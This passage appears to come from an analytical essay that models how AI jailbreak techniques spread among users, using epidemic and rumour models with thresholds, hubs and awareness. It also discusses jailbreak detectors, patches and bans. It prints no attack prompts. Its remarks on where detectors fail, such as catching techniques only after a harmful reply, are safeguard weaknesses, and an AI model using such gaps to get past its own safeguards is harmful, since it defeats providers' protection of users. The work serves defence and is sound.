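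A second system, built for such cases, removes the harmful request from a suspicious prompt and tries ten others in its place, to see whether the rest of the text defeats a model's safeguards in general. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector, even when allowed ten times as many false alarms. But it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector missed. It checks only messages that have already drawn a harmful reply, so at least one user must succeed before it can find a technique.

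The data from Piet and colleagues cannot confirm that weekly retraining would work as well as the 7-day patch, which would hold a technique to about 25 active users. Piet and colleagues simulated 3,000 of their roughly 3,900 jailbreaks from votes on JailbreakChat, treating each prompt as new on the day its net votes peaked and discarding its earlier history. The simulated techniques therefore enter the data when they are already popular, after the days in which an early patch would have done the most good. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

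Automatic bans are risky even with an accurate detector. If, for illustration, one message in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000 would produce about one false alarm for every jailbreak it caught. Blocking the flagged messages would do little harm, but banning their senders would remove about as many innocent users as jailbreakers.

Creo and colleagues studied 2.2 million conversations from six collections, but only WildChat, with about 990,000, had dated conversations over a long enough period to show a trend. The toxicity of users' messages hardly changed, while the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. When replies from before and after the change were compared in pairs, the later reply was less toxic more often than it was more toxic, by about 22 percentage points. Creo and colleagues attribute the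 change to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

An effective patch should produce a sudden and lasting drop. Boredom or bans would probably have changed the users' messages as well. However, the study had no comparison group that kept the old models, and toxic language is only a rough sign of jailbreaking. Toxicity in the replies also rose slightly in the final month, which Creo and colleagues again attribute to an update. If they are right, updates can weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them, and a blocked technique might work again.

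Creo and colleagues also found that users' messages did not become more complex, and they argue against an escalating arms race. This is compatible with the drift Piet and colleagues measured, because a variant only needs to differ from the wordings a detector already recognizes. Users can therefore keep getting past patches without becoming more skilled.

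## Avoidance that responds to overall use

Global awareness, which means reacting to how common a technique is overall, usually does not change the epidemic threshold. Forum members may avoid a widespread technique because they expect bans or find it stale, but when the technique is new, too few people use it to prompt this reaction. User reports do not change the threshold either, because few people can report a technique while it is rare.

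### Why the threshold stays where it is

Suppose that everyone has k links and that a share i of users is active. As i rises, users become more reluctant, so the transmission rate falls from β to βf(i), where f(0) is 1. The SIS equation becomes

di/dt = βk·f(i)·i(1 − i) − δi

As before, only the start matters for the threshold. When i is close to zero, f(i) and 1 − i are both close to 1, which leaves

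di/dt = (βk − δ)i

Linearising the model around zero use gives the same equation as a model without avoidance, so the threshold for β/δ is still 1/k, or 1/λ1 on an uneven network. The threshold also stays the same if users react by dropping the technique sooner, provided the removal rate returns to δ when use is rare.

Mohammed and Alsammani (2026), in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness*, analysed a more detailed disease model in which people withdraw from contact as awareness rises and return as it fades. Awareness grows with the number of infected people and declines through fatigue. They proved that the disease dies out from any starting point if R0 is below 1 and persists if it is above 1. None of the behavioural rates appears in R0, so avoidance does not change the threshold.

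In the simulations in *Modeling disease spreading with adaptive behavior considering local and global information dissemination* (2020), global information also had no effect on the threshold. Once an outbreak had begun, only very strong global information restrained it effectively.

A report by Leitch and colleagues seems to conflict with the linearisation argument. It describes a model by Kotnis and Kuri in which healthy people become less active as infections rise, and the published threshold formula includes that reduction. But when a disease has only just arrived, the number of infections in the formula is close to zero, so the reduction disappears. Leitch and colleagues also report that Rizzo and colleagues found a higher threshold under global awareness in a similar model. The linearisation argument rules that out unless people remain somewhat cautious when nobody is infected, or "threshold"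 means something other than the point at which a new infection can spread.

### How far avoidance can reduce use

To see how much the later course can change, let f(i) be 1/(1 + αi), where α is the strength of the reaction. *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model* (2025) uses the same form for disease. Setting di/dt to zero, with R0 equal to βk/δ, gives R0(1 − i) = 1 + αi, so steady use is

i = (R0 − 1)/(R0 + α)

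A larger α lowers steady use but never brings it to zero while R0 is above 1. The table shows illustrative results for an R0 of 2 in a very large community. The last two columns apply the same reaction to the SIR model, in which users stop for good.

| Strength of reaction (α) | Steady use if users can return | Peak use if they stop for good | Total reach if they stop for good |
|---|---|---|---|
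| 0 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 5.2% | 59% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 51% |

Avoidance lowers the peak far more than the total reach. As active users become rarer, caution fades and the technique resumes spreading among those who haven't tried it, until too few of them are left to sustain it. At an R0 of 2, this happens once half of the community has used the technique, so no value of α brings the total reach below half.

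A strong reaction makes the spread much slower. If α is 100 and users stay active for 10 days on average, the technique would take roughly a year to get to half of its eventual reach, though these numbers are again illustrative. A patch would almost certainly arrive before then, so global awareness could prevent a lot of use without affecting the threshold.

In *Modeling adaptive forward-looking behavior in epidemics on networks*, Nemati Fard, Starnini and Tizzoni (2023) reached a similar result from assumptions about what people want. In their model, people choose how socially active to be by weighing the benefits of contact against the expected harm from infection. They care less about the future than the present, so a benefit a week away counts for about 48% as much as one today. The best choice is a fraction of the form 1/(1 + risk), much like the α model, and Nemati Fard and colleagues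 note that epidemiologists have used such forms for decades.

In simulations of a disease with an R0 of 3, people had 17.4 contacts on average. When people knew only how common the disease was overall, stronger reactions lowered the peak substantially but reduced the total number of infections relatively little. The total fell much more when people knew which of their own contacts were infected.

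Their model applies only if people want to avoid infection. Someone who wants to use a jailbreak has no reason to avoid it merely because others use it, unless its popularity makes a ban or a patch more likely. Some users might hurry to try a popular technique before it stops working. In a real forum, α could therefore be small or even negative.

In a small community, low steady use also makes a technique much more likely to die out by chance. Among 1,000 users who mix freely, steady use of 1% means about ten active users. With illustrative values of 2 for R0, 100 for α and 10 days for the average active period, a technique at that level would last about 15 months on average. Without avoidance, it would last longer than anyone could observe.

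The linearisation argument also fails if users react to the first case. In a community of 1,000, the active share is at least 0.1% while anyone uses the technique. If α were 1,000, a single active user would halve the transmission rate, and the first user of a technique with an R0 of 2 would pass it on to only about one other person on average. A reaction this strong would need someone to spot the technique and warn everyone almost at once.

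### When everyone already knows

Users may also stop sharing a technique because others have already seen it, as in Daley and Kendall's rumour model, which has no epidemic threshold. In the later, simplified Maki–Thompson model, spreaders contact people at random. When one spreader contacts another, only the one who made contact stops spreading, rather than both as in Daley and Kendall's model.

About 20% of people never hear the rumour in either model, according to *Stochastic rumors on random trees* (2021). A counting argument explains the figure for Maki–Thompson. Everyone who hears the rumour makes exactly one failed contact, after which they stop. There is also one successful contact for each person who hears it, so the total number of contacts is twice the number of hearers. If r is the share of people who hear the rumour, the average person receives 2r contacts, and the chance of receiving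 none is e^(−2r). Therefore

1 − r = e^(−2r)

This gives an r of about 0.797, so about 20.3% never hear the rumour. Duan and Ganesh (2020), in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, credit Sudbury with the original proof and extend it to spreaders who stop only after several failed contacts. By their formula, about 6% never hear the rumour if spreaders stop after two failures, and about 2% if they stop after three.

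Making people less willing to pass on the rumour steadily reduces its final reach, but never to zero, so this does not create a threshold. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, gives the final reach when contacts succeed at rate β and failed contacts make people stop at a different rate, σ. The 2 in the equation above becomes 1 + β/σ. As an illustration, about 18% of people hear the rumour if β is a tenth of σ, and about 2% if it is a hundredth.

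This result assumes that everyone mixes freely. The physicist Damián Zanette found in simulations that a rumour can die out near its origin when most contacts are local, because spreaders keep meeting the same people. Small Discord servers with overlapping membership might produce a similar effect.

### How forgetting restores the threshold

Jailbreak users also lose interest for reasons unconnected with what others know. Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, added this to the Maki–Thompson model by letting spreaders forget the rumour, or tire of it, at a constant rate. In the notation used here, with s for the share of active spreaders, u for the share who haven't heard the rumour and q for the share who have stopped, their equation for a network in which everyone has k links is

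ds/dt = βk·us − σk·s(s + q) − δs

At the start, s and q are both tiny. The middle term multiplies two tiny numbers, so it has almost no effect compared with the first and last terms, which each contain only one. The rumour therefore spreads only if βk/δ exceeds 1, which is the SIR condition and does not depend on σ.

Raising σ does not change the threshold, but it greatly reduces the rumour's reach. When βk/δ is 2, the rumour reaches about 80% of people if σ is zero, 45% if σ equals β, and 9% if σ is ten times β. When βk/δ is 0.9, it dies out whatever the value of σ. These illustrative figures come from Nekovee and colleagues' formula for the final reach.

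They also solved their equations for a random network of a million people with an average of seven contacts each. The threshold for β/δ was about 0.125 at every value of σ they tried. On a network with large hubs, the threshold was much lower.

In the same calculations, when people stopped passing on the rumour only because others already knew it, hubs made it spread faster at first, but it finally reached fewer people than on the random network. The hubs heard it early, soon met others who knew it, and stopped passing it on. If a prominent jailbreaker behaved like this, many followers might never hear of a technique.

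Data from Twitter give some reason to doubt that prominent accounts stop so early. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* reports that well-connected users there start larger cascades, contrary to what standard rumour models predict. Researchers could reproduce this pattern by assuming that only about one in a thousand people who received a message passed it on.

Some users surely stop jailbreaking on their own, so jailbreak sharing should have a threshold. But if they stop slowly compared with how fast they share, the threshold may be so low that it matters little in practice.

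### Learning to quit from those who have quit

Users might also give up a technique because former users tell them that it no longer works or isn't worth the risk. In the model that Cannarella and Spechler applied to MySpace and Facebook, members leave at a rate proportional to the share of people who have already left or who oppose joining. If q is that share, u the share who might still join and ν the rate of learned quitting, the number of members grows only if

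βu > νq

Before anyone has quit, q is zero, so any β above zero is enough for use to grow. Learned quitting by itself therefore produces no threshold, as in the rumour models. There is a threshold if some people oppose the technique from the beginning. In an illustrative calculation where 10% do, β must be at least 11% of ν for use to grow.

On the MySpace data, the model's squared error was 75% lower than plain SIR's, partly because it could reproduce how users left slowly at first and faster once others had gone. The model predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017, but the site passed two billion monthly users in 2017.

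The prediction relied on only about a year of falling Google searches for "Facebook". Cannarella and Spechler also multiplied the search counts after early October 2012 by 0.804 to remove a sudden jump that they attributed to a change in Google's search algorithm. They acknowledged that without the data after 2012, the model could also be consistent with Facebook staying the same size indefinitely. Searches are also an imperfect measure of use, because people who open the app on their phones don't need to search for the site.

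A more basic problem is that every network in the model must eventually decline, because people who leave never return, and they keep persuading others to leave. The assumption that they never return would also be wrong for jailbreaks, since former users can return when someone publishes a new variant.

### Plateaus and repeated waves

Global awareness can hold use at a roughly constant level long before a community runs out of unaware users. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, studied this effect for COVID-19. They assumed that people reduce contact when daily deaths are high and relax when deaths fall. In their model, deaths rise quickly and then level off near

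critical death rate × (R0 − 1)^(1/m)

The critical death rate is the one that halves transmission, and m measures how sharply people react around it. As an illustration, if R0 is 3, m is 2 and 50 deaths a day halve transmission, deaths level off at about 71 a day. If deaths fall below this level, people relax and infections rise again.

On such a plateau, each infected person infects about one other, whatever the value of R0. A jailbreak technique in steady use could therefore be close to the threshold, or it could be highly contagious and held back only by users' caution. In the second case, use would jump as soon as users stopped worrying.

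Delays can turn a plateau into waves because people react to conditions that have already changed. Weitz and colleagues varied the average hospital stay before death from 7 to 28 days and found larger oscillations with longer stays. Forum members may likewise learn about a technique's popularity late, for example from news stories or reports of bans. In the SIS version of the α model, with an R0 of 2, an α of 10 and an average active period of 10 days, a delay of more than about 40 days would make use rise and fall indefinitely, with each cycle taking about 140 days. Shorter delays would produce smaller waves that die away. These figures are illustrative, and a technique that works for only a week would not last long enough to complete a cycle.

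Mohammed and Alsammani found that waves can continue even without a built-in delay. People in their model take time to withdraw and to return, so behaviour lags behind the disease. In a version where people adjusted instantly, the steady level was always stable.

Evidence from COVID-19 only partly supports the simplest awareness model. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's data on people's movements in 17 US states. In most of these states, people began to move around more before deaths peaked, but the model predicted they would do so afterwards. Adding fatigue brought the model closer to the data, especially when it also assumed that people kept some precautions, such as wearing masks.

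Fatigue probably matters for jailbreaks too, since a user worried by one round of bans may have forgotten it a month later. In Mohammed and Alsammani's model, fatigue and response speed affect long-run prevalence only through their ratio. With their standard values, prevalence is about 1.6%, compared with 5.8% if nobody reacts. About four-fifths of the reduction comes from healthy people withdrawing, and the rest from infected people withdrawing. As fatigue approaches zero, so does prevalence, but R0 stays the same.

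### Caution that exists beforehand

Caution raises the threshold if it is already present when the technique appears. Some users may have decided never to use jailbreaks because they fear losing their accounts or disapprove of them. If a random share c of users never adopts the technique, each link leads to one of them with probability c. R0 is then multiplied by 1 − c, and the threshold by

1/(1 − c)

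In the example community, the threshold for T would rise from 2.4% to 4.8% if half of all users were cautious, and to about 12% if 80% were. These figures are illustrative. Take-up rates measured in a real community already include people who would always refuse, so subtracting them again when estimating R0 from those rates would count them twice.

The effect of caution depends heavily on who is cautious. If all 950 ordinary members of the example community refused the technique but the 50 hubs did not, the threshold would rise only from 2.4% to about 2.5%, because the hubs have so many links to one another. The technique could still spread, but only among the hubs, who make up 5% of users. If 25 of the hubs refused instead, the threshold would almost double, just as it would if they were removed. *Self-initiated behavioural change and disease resurgence on activity-driven networks* (2020)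 similarly found that nearly everyone must change their behaviour to stop a disease if the most active people are the last to do so.

Whether caution counts as standing caution depends on its source. *Effects of awareness diffusion and self-initiated awareness behavior on epidemic spreading* (2015) discusses an earlier model in which the media made people aware at a fixed rate, even when the disease had almost disappeared, and that rate affected the epidemic threshold. When the researchers instead made media coverage proportional to the number of infections, it no longer affected the threshold.

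Mohammed and Alsammani found the same contrast when they added a constant source of awareness, such as media coverage or the memory of an earlier outbreak. In an illustrative calculation with their standard values, using that source to keep awareness at half its maximum would lower R0 from 2.73 to about 1.04. A provider might therefore raise the threshold for every new technique by regularly reminding users about bans, whereas issuing warnings only after a technique became popular would not raise it.

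Awareness can also sustain itself by spreading from person to person. According to *Oscillations in epidemic models with spread of awareness* (2016), a disease may be unable to invade a population that has already encountered the warning, even if it could invade one that hasn't. As another illustration, suppose a general warning against jailbreaks has a reproduction number of 3 and users who have heard it never adopt a jailbreak. The share of users who have heard the warning would settle at two-thirds, and a new technique would need an R0 above 3 to spread.

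An outbreak may itself create this lasting caution. In *How complex behavioural contagion can prevent infectious diseases from becoming endemic* (2026), an epidemic can lead so many people to adopt protective behaviour that they keep encouraging one another after infections fall, and the disease disappears. In some cases, a disease with a moderate R0 persists while one with a higher R0 is eliminated, because only the larger outbreak provokes a strong enough response. Similarly, a jailbreak scandal could turn a forum against the practice. The technique that caused the scandal would already have taken off, but the next technique would face a higher threshold while the caution lasted.

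## Avoidance that responds to one's own contacts

Local awareness means reacting to use among one's own contacts. It can raise the epidemic threshold, whereas global awareness usually cannot. Suppose ten people in a community of a million use a new technique. Overall use is 0.001%, too low to alarm anyone. But for a user with four contacts, one of whom uses the technique, local use is 25%. People can pick up a technique only from a contact who uses it, so everyone who could take it up has at least one such contact, however rare the technique is elsewhere. The reaction therefore stays strong when overall use is close to zero, and conditions at that point determine the threshold.

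Let f(s/k) be the factor by which a user with k contacts, s of them active, reduces the chance of taking up the technique. Early on, hardly anyone has more than one active contact, so s is 1 and the reproduction number is

R0 = T × Σₖ P(k)·k(k − 1)·f(1/k) / ⟨k⟩

where P(k) is the share of users with k links. Without a reaction, f is 1 and this is the usual SIR formula. If everyone has 4 links, R0 is 3T times f(1/4).

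For example, if take-up is scaled by the fraction from the global model, 1/(1 + α × share), with α set to 4, having one active contact in four halves a user's take-up. The threshold for T then doubles from 33% to 67%, whereas the same reaction to overall use would leave it at 33%. A technique with a T above 67% would still spread. To stop every technique in this network, the reaction would have to cut take-up to less than a third of its usual level.

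In *The spread of awareness and its impact on epidemic outbreaks* (2009), Funk, Gilad and colleagues found a similar limit for diseases. In a well-mixed population, awareness made outbreaks smaller but did not change the threshold. When people reacted to an outbreak near them, awareness could stop the disease, but only if the infection rate was low enough. Scientific Computing World's *simulations reveal importance communication during disease outbreaks* describes the aware people as a protective cordon, which forms if they react quickly and the disease spreads slowly. Funk told the magazine that the work was still a theoretical model.

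Awareness of this kind begins with first-hand observation and weakens as people pass it on. *Misinformation can prevent the suppression of epidemics* models this by multiplying susceptibility by 1 − ρᵏ, where k is the number of steps from the source and ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ were 0.8, for example, someone who heard directly from an infected person would have 20% of the normal susceptibility, rising to 36% at second hand and 67% at fifth hand. A warning from a friend who has just lost an account may likewise have more effect than a rumour about bans.

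### Why some equations miss the effect

Several papers conclude that local awareness leaves the threshold unchanged. *Networked SIS Epidemics with Awareness* (2016) uses a mean-field approximation to prove this for people who react to infections among their contacts and to a broadcast of overall infections. The review *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019) reports that information about local infections had no effect on the threshold in a model by Pan and Yan.

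Silva, Anteneodo and Ferreira (2022), in *Epidemic outbreaks with adaptive prevention on complex networks*, compared mean-field equations with simulations of the same SIR model. Susceptible people began taking precautions at a rate proportional to the share of infected people, either among their contacts (local awareness) or in the whole population (global awareness), and stopped at a rate proportional to the share who were not infected. In the equations, neither rule changed the epidemic threshold. In simulations of 100,000 people with four contacts each, only local awareness raised it substantially.

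The equations fail because they replace the actual state of a user's contacts with the average probability that a contact is active. This probability is tiny at the start, so the equations produce almost no avoidance. In the simulation, a user who is about to become active always has at least one active contact to react to.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of awareness on epidemic spreading in networks*, kept the effect by working out the reaction for each possible number of infected contacts before taking the average. In their SIS model, s infected contacts out of k multiply the infection rate by 1 − w·s/k, where w is between 0 and 1. With one infected contact, a person's k links count as only k − w, and the threshold becomes

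β/δ = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − w⟨k⟩)

The formula does not include the strength of global awareness. In the network where everyone has 4 links, the strongest reaction the formula allows (w = 1) would raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.33 (an illustrative calculation). Wu and colleagues' simulations on networks of 10,000 people confirmed that the threshold rose with local awareness and did not change with global awareness.

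In the simulations of Silva and colleagues, local awareness also delayed and lowered the peak, while global awareness hardly changed it. Faster local reactions blocked transmission close to each case, so fewer people were taking precautions at any one time. However, *Networked SIS Epidemics with Awareness* describes networks of tight, widely separated clusters where global or long-range information worked better once the disease had become established. Many people in those networks had not yet been exposed, and a warning from their own contacts would have come late.

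### Hubs barely notice

In the example community, the same reaction raises the threshold only from 2.4% to 2.5% if take-up by a user with k links is multiplied by 1/(1 + 4/k). Ordinary users halve their take-up when one of their 4 contacts is active. But hubs account for nearly all the onward spread, and a hub with one active contact out of 80 (1.25%) reduces its take-up by only about 5%.

Silva and colleagues also found this weakness in simulations. They compared the network of people with four contacts each with a power-law network that had a similar average, 4.27. Local awareness raised the threshold in both, but by less in the power-law network. With R0 at 2.4 in both networks, the strongest reaction they tested cut the peak more than fivefold in the equal-contact network and nearly threefold in the power-law network. Hubs were slow to take precautions and quick to drop them, since nearly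 everyone they knew was uninfected. When everyone took precautions 20 times as readily as they dropped them, local awareness became much more effective, especially in the power-law network.

Bagnoli, Liò and Sguanci (2007), in *Risk perception in epidemic modeling*, had shown how far the problem can go. In their SIS model, a person's risk of infection from each infected contact falls by the factor

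e^(−J·s/k)

where J is the level of precaution. If everyone has k contacts, the disease dies out once J exceeds k·ln R0. For a technique with an R0 of 2 and users with 4 links, J would need to be about 2.8. In the example community, it would need to be about 52. At that level, an ordinary user with one active contact would almost never take up the technique, and all this extra caution would be needed just to halve take-up among hubs. These figures are illustrative.

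Bagnoli and colleagues also simulated a power-law network so unequal that no value of J could stop the disease. The best-connected people were ill most of the time. The disease could die out only when the researchers replaced s/k with (s/k)^θ, for a θ below 1, which makes a small share of infected contacts seem more serious. Their equations did not predict this extinction. They attributed it to chance fluctuations among hubs and thought it might depend on the network being finite. In the example community, a θ of 0.5 would reduce the J needed from 52 to about 6.

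### Reacting to numbers instead of shares

Hubs' ability to help suppress an epidemic depends on whether they react to the number or the proportion of their contacts who are infected. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Suppression of epidemic spreading in complex networks by local information based behavioral responses*, objected to using the proportion, since someone with 50 infected contacts out of 100 should be more worried than someone with 5 out of 10. In their model, each infected contact reduces the transmission rate by a fixed fraction a, regardless of how many contacts the person has. The threshold then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − a) in both the SIS and SIR models, however unevenly contacts are distributed across the network.

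The table shows what difference this makes. The figures are illustrative thresholds for T.

| Reaction to one active contact | Everyone has 4 links | Example community |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.4% |
| Take-up falls by the factor 1/(1 + 4/k) | 67% | 2.5% |
| Everyone halves take-up | 67% | 4.8% |
| Only ordinary users halve take-up | 67% | 2.4% |
| Only hubs halve take-up | No hubs | 4.6% |

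Hubs therefore provide nearly all the benefit when everyone reacts equally. Zhang and colleagues call them a "double-edged sword" because they can drive an outbreak or suppress it, depending on how they respond. In their SIS simulations, people with a moderate number of contacts had the highest infection rates. Those with few contacts had little exposure, while hubs had so many infected contacts that they became very cautious.

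The evidence on how well-connected people behave is mixed. Zhang and colleagues point to popular websites and important routers, which have better protection because they attract more attacks. Silva and colleagues cite data from the COVID-19 pandemic suggesting that socially active people were more reluctant to cut their contacts and left quarantine earlier. A prominent jailbreaker has more to lose from a ban than an occasional user, but may owe that prominence to trying every new technique. People who run jailbreak channels seem likely to keep trying new techniques despite the risk of a ban, while well-connected users who rarely post jailbreaks seem likely to be more cautious.

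Some hubs might be careful because they know many people. Wu and colleagues call this contact awareness, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone is infected. If take-up along each link were inversely proportional to the square root of a user's number of links, the SIS threshold in the example community would rise from 0.023 to about 0.18. Adding the strongest local reaction in their formula would raise it by another 6%, compared with about 2% without contact awareness. These figures are illustrative, but contact awareness also made local awareness more effective in the simulations.

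### Alert users and a second threshold

In the formulas of Bagnoli and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, the reaction to infected contacts disappears as soon as those contacts recover. Sahneh and Scoglio instead gave people an alert state that persists. In the terms used here, an unaware user becomes alert at rate κ for each active contact. An alert user can still take up the technique, but at a lower rate, βₐ. If qᵢ is the probability that user i is alert, Sahneh and Scoglio's equations are

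dpᵢ/dt = [β(1 − pᵢ − qᵢ) + βₐqᵢ] Σⱼ aᵢⱼpⱼ − δpᵢ

dqᵢ/dt = [κ(1 − pᵢ − qᵢ) − βₐqᵢ] Σⱼ aᵢⱼpⱼ

Use begins to grow at the usual threshold, a β/δ of 1/λ1, because nobody is alert at the start. But growth does not guarantee that the technique will last. As it spreads, it leaves alert users behind, and it persists only if β/δ also exceeds

1/λ1 + (κ/βₐ)(1/λ1 − βₐ/δ)

Between the two values, a technique spreads for a while and then dies out. Sahneh and Scoglio simulated a random network of 320 people, with 2% infected at first. The disease persisted at a lower level when alert people caught it at two-thirds of the normal rate, and died out when they caught it at one-third.

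If each user has 4 links, κ is half of δ, and βₐ is a tenth of δ, use begins to grow at a β/δ of 0.25 but persists only above 1.0. The higher threshold exists only if βₐ/δ is below 1/λ1, since otherwise the technique could persist even if every user were alert. In the example community, 1/λ1 is about 0.023, so a βₐ of a tenth of δ is too high. Alert users there would have to be more than four times as cautious for alertness to eliminate any technique that had begun to grow.

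### What happens when alertness fades

Sahneh and Scoglio assumed that alert people never relax. Juher, Kiss and Saldaña (2014), in *Analysis of an epidemic model with awareness decay on regular random networks*, showed that the higher threshold depends entirely on this assumption. If awareness doesn't decay, the disease can die out and leave any of a range of mixtures of alert and unaware people, and it cannot return if enough of them are alert. If awareness decays at any constant rate, however slow, alert people gradually become unaware again. The only possible disease-free end state is then one in which nobody is alert, which the disease can always invade above the ordinary threshold. Infections then oscillate around a steady level instead of dying out.

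If alertness fades slowly, the share of users active in the long run is still low. Suppose β/δ is 0.8 in the 4-link network, with the other rates as before. The technique would die out if alertness were permanent, and 69% of users would be active if nobody became alert. If users stay active for 10 days on average and alertness lasts 1,000 days, about 5% would be active in the long run, falling to about 0.7% if alertness lasts 10,000 days. These illustrative figures come from the mean-field equations. In a community of 1,000, 0.7% is seven people, so the technique could easily disappear by chance before alertness had faded.

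Juher and colleagues mention that fewer people wore face masks when they had a cold in the years after the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong. Jailbreak users probably relax sooner, since a ban harms them far less than a serious illness would. A new variant of a jailbreak might also seem safe to someone who was wary of the original.

Fading does not cancel every benefit of local awareness. The equations for the alert state are mean-field equations, so they overlook the race between adoption and alertness when a technique first reaches someone. Assume that alert users never take it up. A user with one active contact may then take up the technique, at rate β, or become alert, at rate κ, or the contact may stop first, at rate δ. The chance of take-up is

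β/(β + κ + δ)

In an illustrative calculation for the 4-link network, the SIR threshold for β/δ doubles from 0.5 to 1 if κ equals δ. To produce this increase, people need to stay alert only until the contact loses interest. That probably explains why Silva and colleagues saw a higher threshold even when people dropped their precautions quickly.

### Warnings that spread on their own network

People can also hear a warning from someone who has never met an infected person. In 2013, Granell, Gómez and Arenas modelled this with two networks that connect the same people, one for the disease and one for awareness. Unaware people learn of the disease from aware contacts or by catching it, and they can later forget about it. Aware people who are not infected catch the disease at a fraction g of the normal rate.

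*Coevolution spreading in complex networks* gives the resulting threshold. Each person's links in the disease network count for less if that person is likely to be aware. If Aᵢ is the probability that person i is aware, the link from j to i has the weight

[1 − (1 − g)Aᵢ]·aᵢⱼ

and the threshold is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the table of these weights. Awareness has a threshold of its own. Below it, a warning dies out when the disease is rare, every Aᵢ is zero and the epidemic threshold takes its ordinary value. Above it, warnings keep circulating even without the disease, and the epidemic threshold rises. Granell and colleagues called the point where this begins the metacritical point.

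If both networks are the same and aware users never adopt the technique, it can spread only if its β/δ exceeds the corresponding ratio for the warning. In the example community, a warning with a ratio of 0.05 would raise the technique's threshold from 0.023 to 0.05, although only about 8% of users would be aware of the warning at any time. This is because the warning reaches hubs through their many links, so about 56% of them would be aware. Hubs are therefore easy to warn even if they hardly notice a single active contact. These figures are illustrative.

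When people do not forget a warning, its effect on the epidemic threshold depends on whether it spreads faster than the disease. The review describes an SIR model by Wang and colleagues in which a share of those who hear the warning get vaccinated. If the disease has a higher reproduction number than the warning, the threshold does not change, because the disease arrives first. If the warning spreads faster, the threshold rises in proportion to 1/(1 − v), where v is the share of people vaccinated. A warning about a jailbreak usually starts later than the technique, because someone has to lose an account or notice a patch first.

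Funk and colleagues found that local awareness works better when the two networks overlap, especially if they are highly clustered. The review reports that overlap instead helps the disease in a model by Juher and Saldaña. But the formula it gives implies that more overlap lowers the average transmission rate whenever aware people are less susceptible, which agrees with Funk and colleagues. On a Discord server where members exchange both techniques and news of bans, the two networks overlap nearly completely, which should favour avoidance.

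Servers also let people hear a warning as a group. *Impact of high-order time-delayed information on epidemic propagation in multiplex networks* models awareness spreading through groups of three as well as the usual pairs, and finds that both raise the epidemic threshold. The groups matter most when awareness spreads weakly between pairs. Delays in the information do not affect the threshold in this model.

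### When active users hold back

So far, only people who might take up a technique have reacted. Active users can also react, by sharing the technique less when many of their contacts already use it. They don't have to care about others to do this, because there is little point in posting a technique to people who already have it.

*Epidemic paradox induced by awareness driven network dynamics* (Kolok, Ódor and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of an SIS model in which people reduced transmission as more of their contacts became infected. Only susceptible people reacted in the first version, only infected people in the second, and everyone in the third. On very unequal networks, the epidemic was smallest when only infected people reacted, even though fewer people were being careful than when everyone reacted.

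The explanation again involves hubs. When susceptible hubs protect themselves, they stay uninfected, so their contacts see no reason for caution and the disease circulates among the many people with fewer links. When only infected people react, hubs catch the disease, which warns their infected contacts to transmit less. Kolok and colleagues derived a formula for how the number of infected people grows with the size of the network. In an illustrative case with a power-law exponent of 2.5 and an average degree that grows as the fifth root of the network's size, their formula implies that a network ten times larger would have about 6.3 times as many infections if everyone reacted, but about 4 times as many if only infected people did.

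The paradox appeared in 5 of 17 real social and computer networks, including followers on the photo site Flickr and mutual followers on GitHub. It was more likely where people had many links on average and hubs tended to link to people with few links. Shuffling the links while keeping each person's number of links the same made it appear in five more networks.

This result concerns the size of an established epidemic, not the threshold. In the first few steps, the disease grew most slowly when everyone reacted. A jailbreak technique that works for only a week might never get past that early stage, so a community trying to stop one would do better if potential users were cautious too.

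How strongly infected people hold back is partly an empirical question. *Epidemic-induced local awareness behavior inferred from surveys and genetic sequence data* (2024) tests several formulas for it, including 1/(1 + α × the number of infected contacts). People may also respond by changing their contacts, but Sahneh, Vajdi and colleagues (2018) found in *Contact Adaption during Epidemics* that this can even lower the threshold if people switch too slowly.

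### Can users see what their contacts do?

This kind of avoidance depends on people knowing which of their contacts are infected. Bagnoli and colleagues assumed that the illness has visible symptoms, Sahneh and Scoglio that people can observe their neighbours' states, and Silva and colleagues that infection can be noticed at once. Jailbreaking happens in a private conversation with a model, so contacts learn of it only if the user posts the prompt, shows off the result or complains about a ban. Most members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak probably read without posting, so other members can't tell which techniques they have used.

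The person who shows a user a technique is an active contact, and measured take-up rates already include any reaction to that person, just as they include standing caution. Local awareness can therefore raise the threshold above what those rates imply only if users notice a contact's use before anyone offers them the technique.

An illustrative comparison of the rates of adoption and alertness shows roughly how much visibility matters. With κ equal to δ, the threshold for β/δ in the 4-link network was 1 when users could see everything their contacts did. If they noticed only a fifth of it, they would become alert at a fifth of the rate, and the threshold would be 0.6, not far above the 0.5 that applies when users don't react at all.

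Users may also misjudge how many of their contacts use a given technique. In a forum devoted to jailbreaks, nearly every post concerns one, so members may greatly overestimate the share. Members of a general ChatGPT forum may underestimate it because few posts there concern jailbreaks. Users react to the share they perceive, so the same technique could have a high threshold in one forum and a low one in another.

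Users might also ignore the first active contact they notice. In a later version of the vaccination model by Wang and colleagues, people who have heard the warning get vaccinated only if the number of their infected contacts exceeds a set limit. Awareness can raise the epidemic threshold if one infected contact is enough to prompt vaccination, but not if people wait for two, because hardly anyone has two infected contacts at the start of an outbreak.

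Data from Italy's first COVID-19 wave suggest that people may indeed wait. *Collective impact of opinion formation on agent-based epidemic dynamics* (2026) fitted a model of risk perception to the wave and found that behaviour changed faster once infections were common. The model relates perception to the total number of infections, so it doesn't show how people responded to a single sick friend. The result also may not carry over to jailbreaks, since a friend's illness is much more alarming than a friend's jailbreak.

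Bagnoli and colleagues proposed testing their assumption by comparing diseases people can see with diseases they can't. A similar comparison for jailbreaks would need techniques that work equally well but differ in how openly people use them. It would also have to record how many contacts each user showed the technique to, because open use gives people more reason to be careful but also exposes more of them to the technique.

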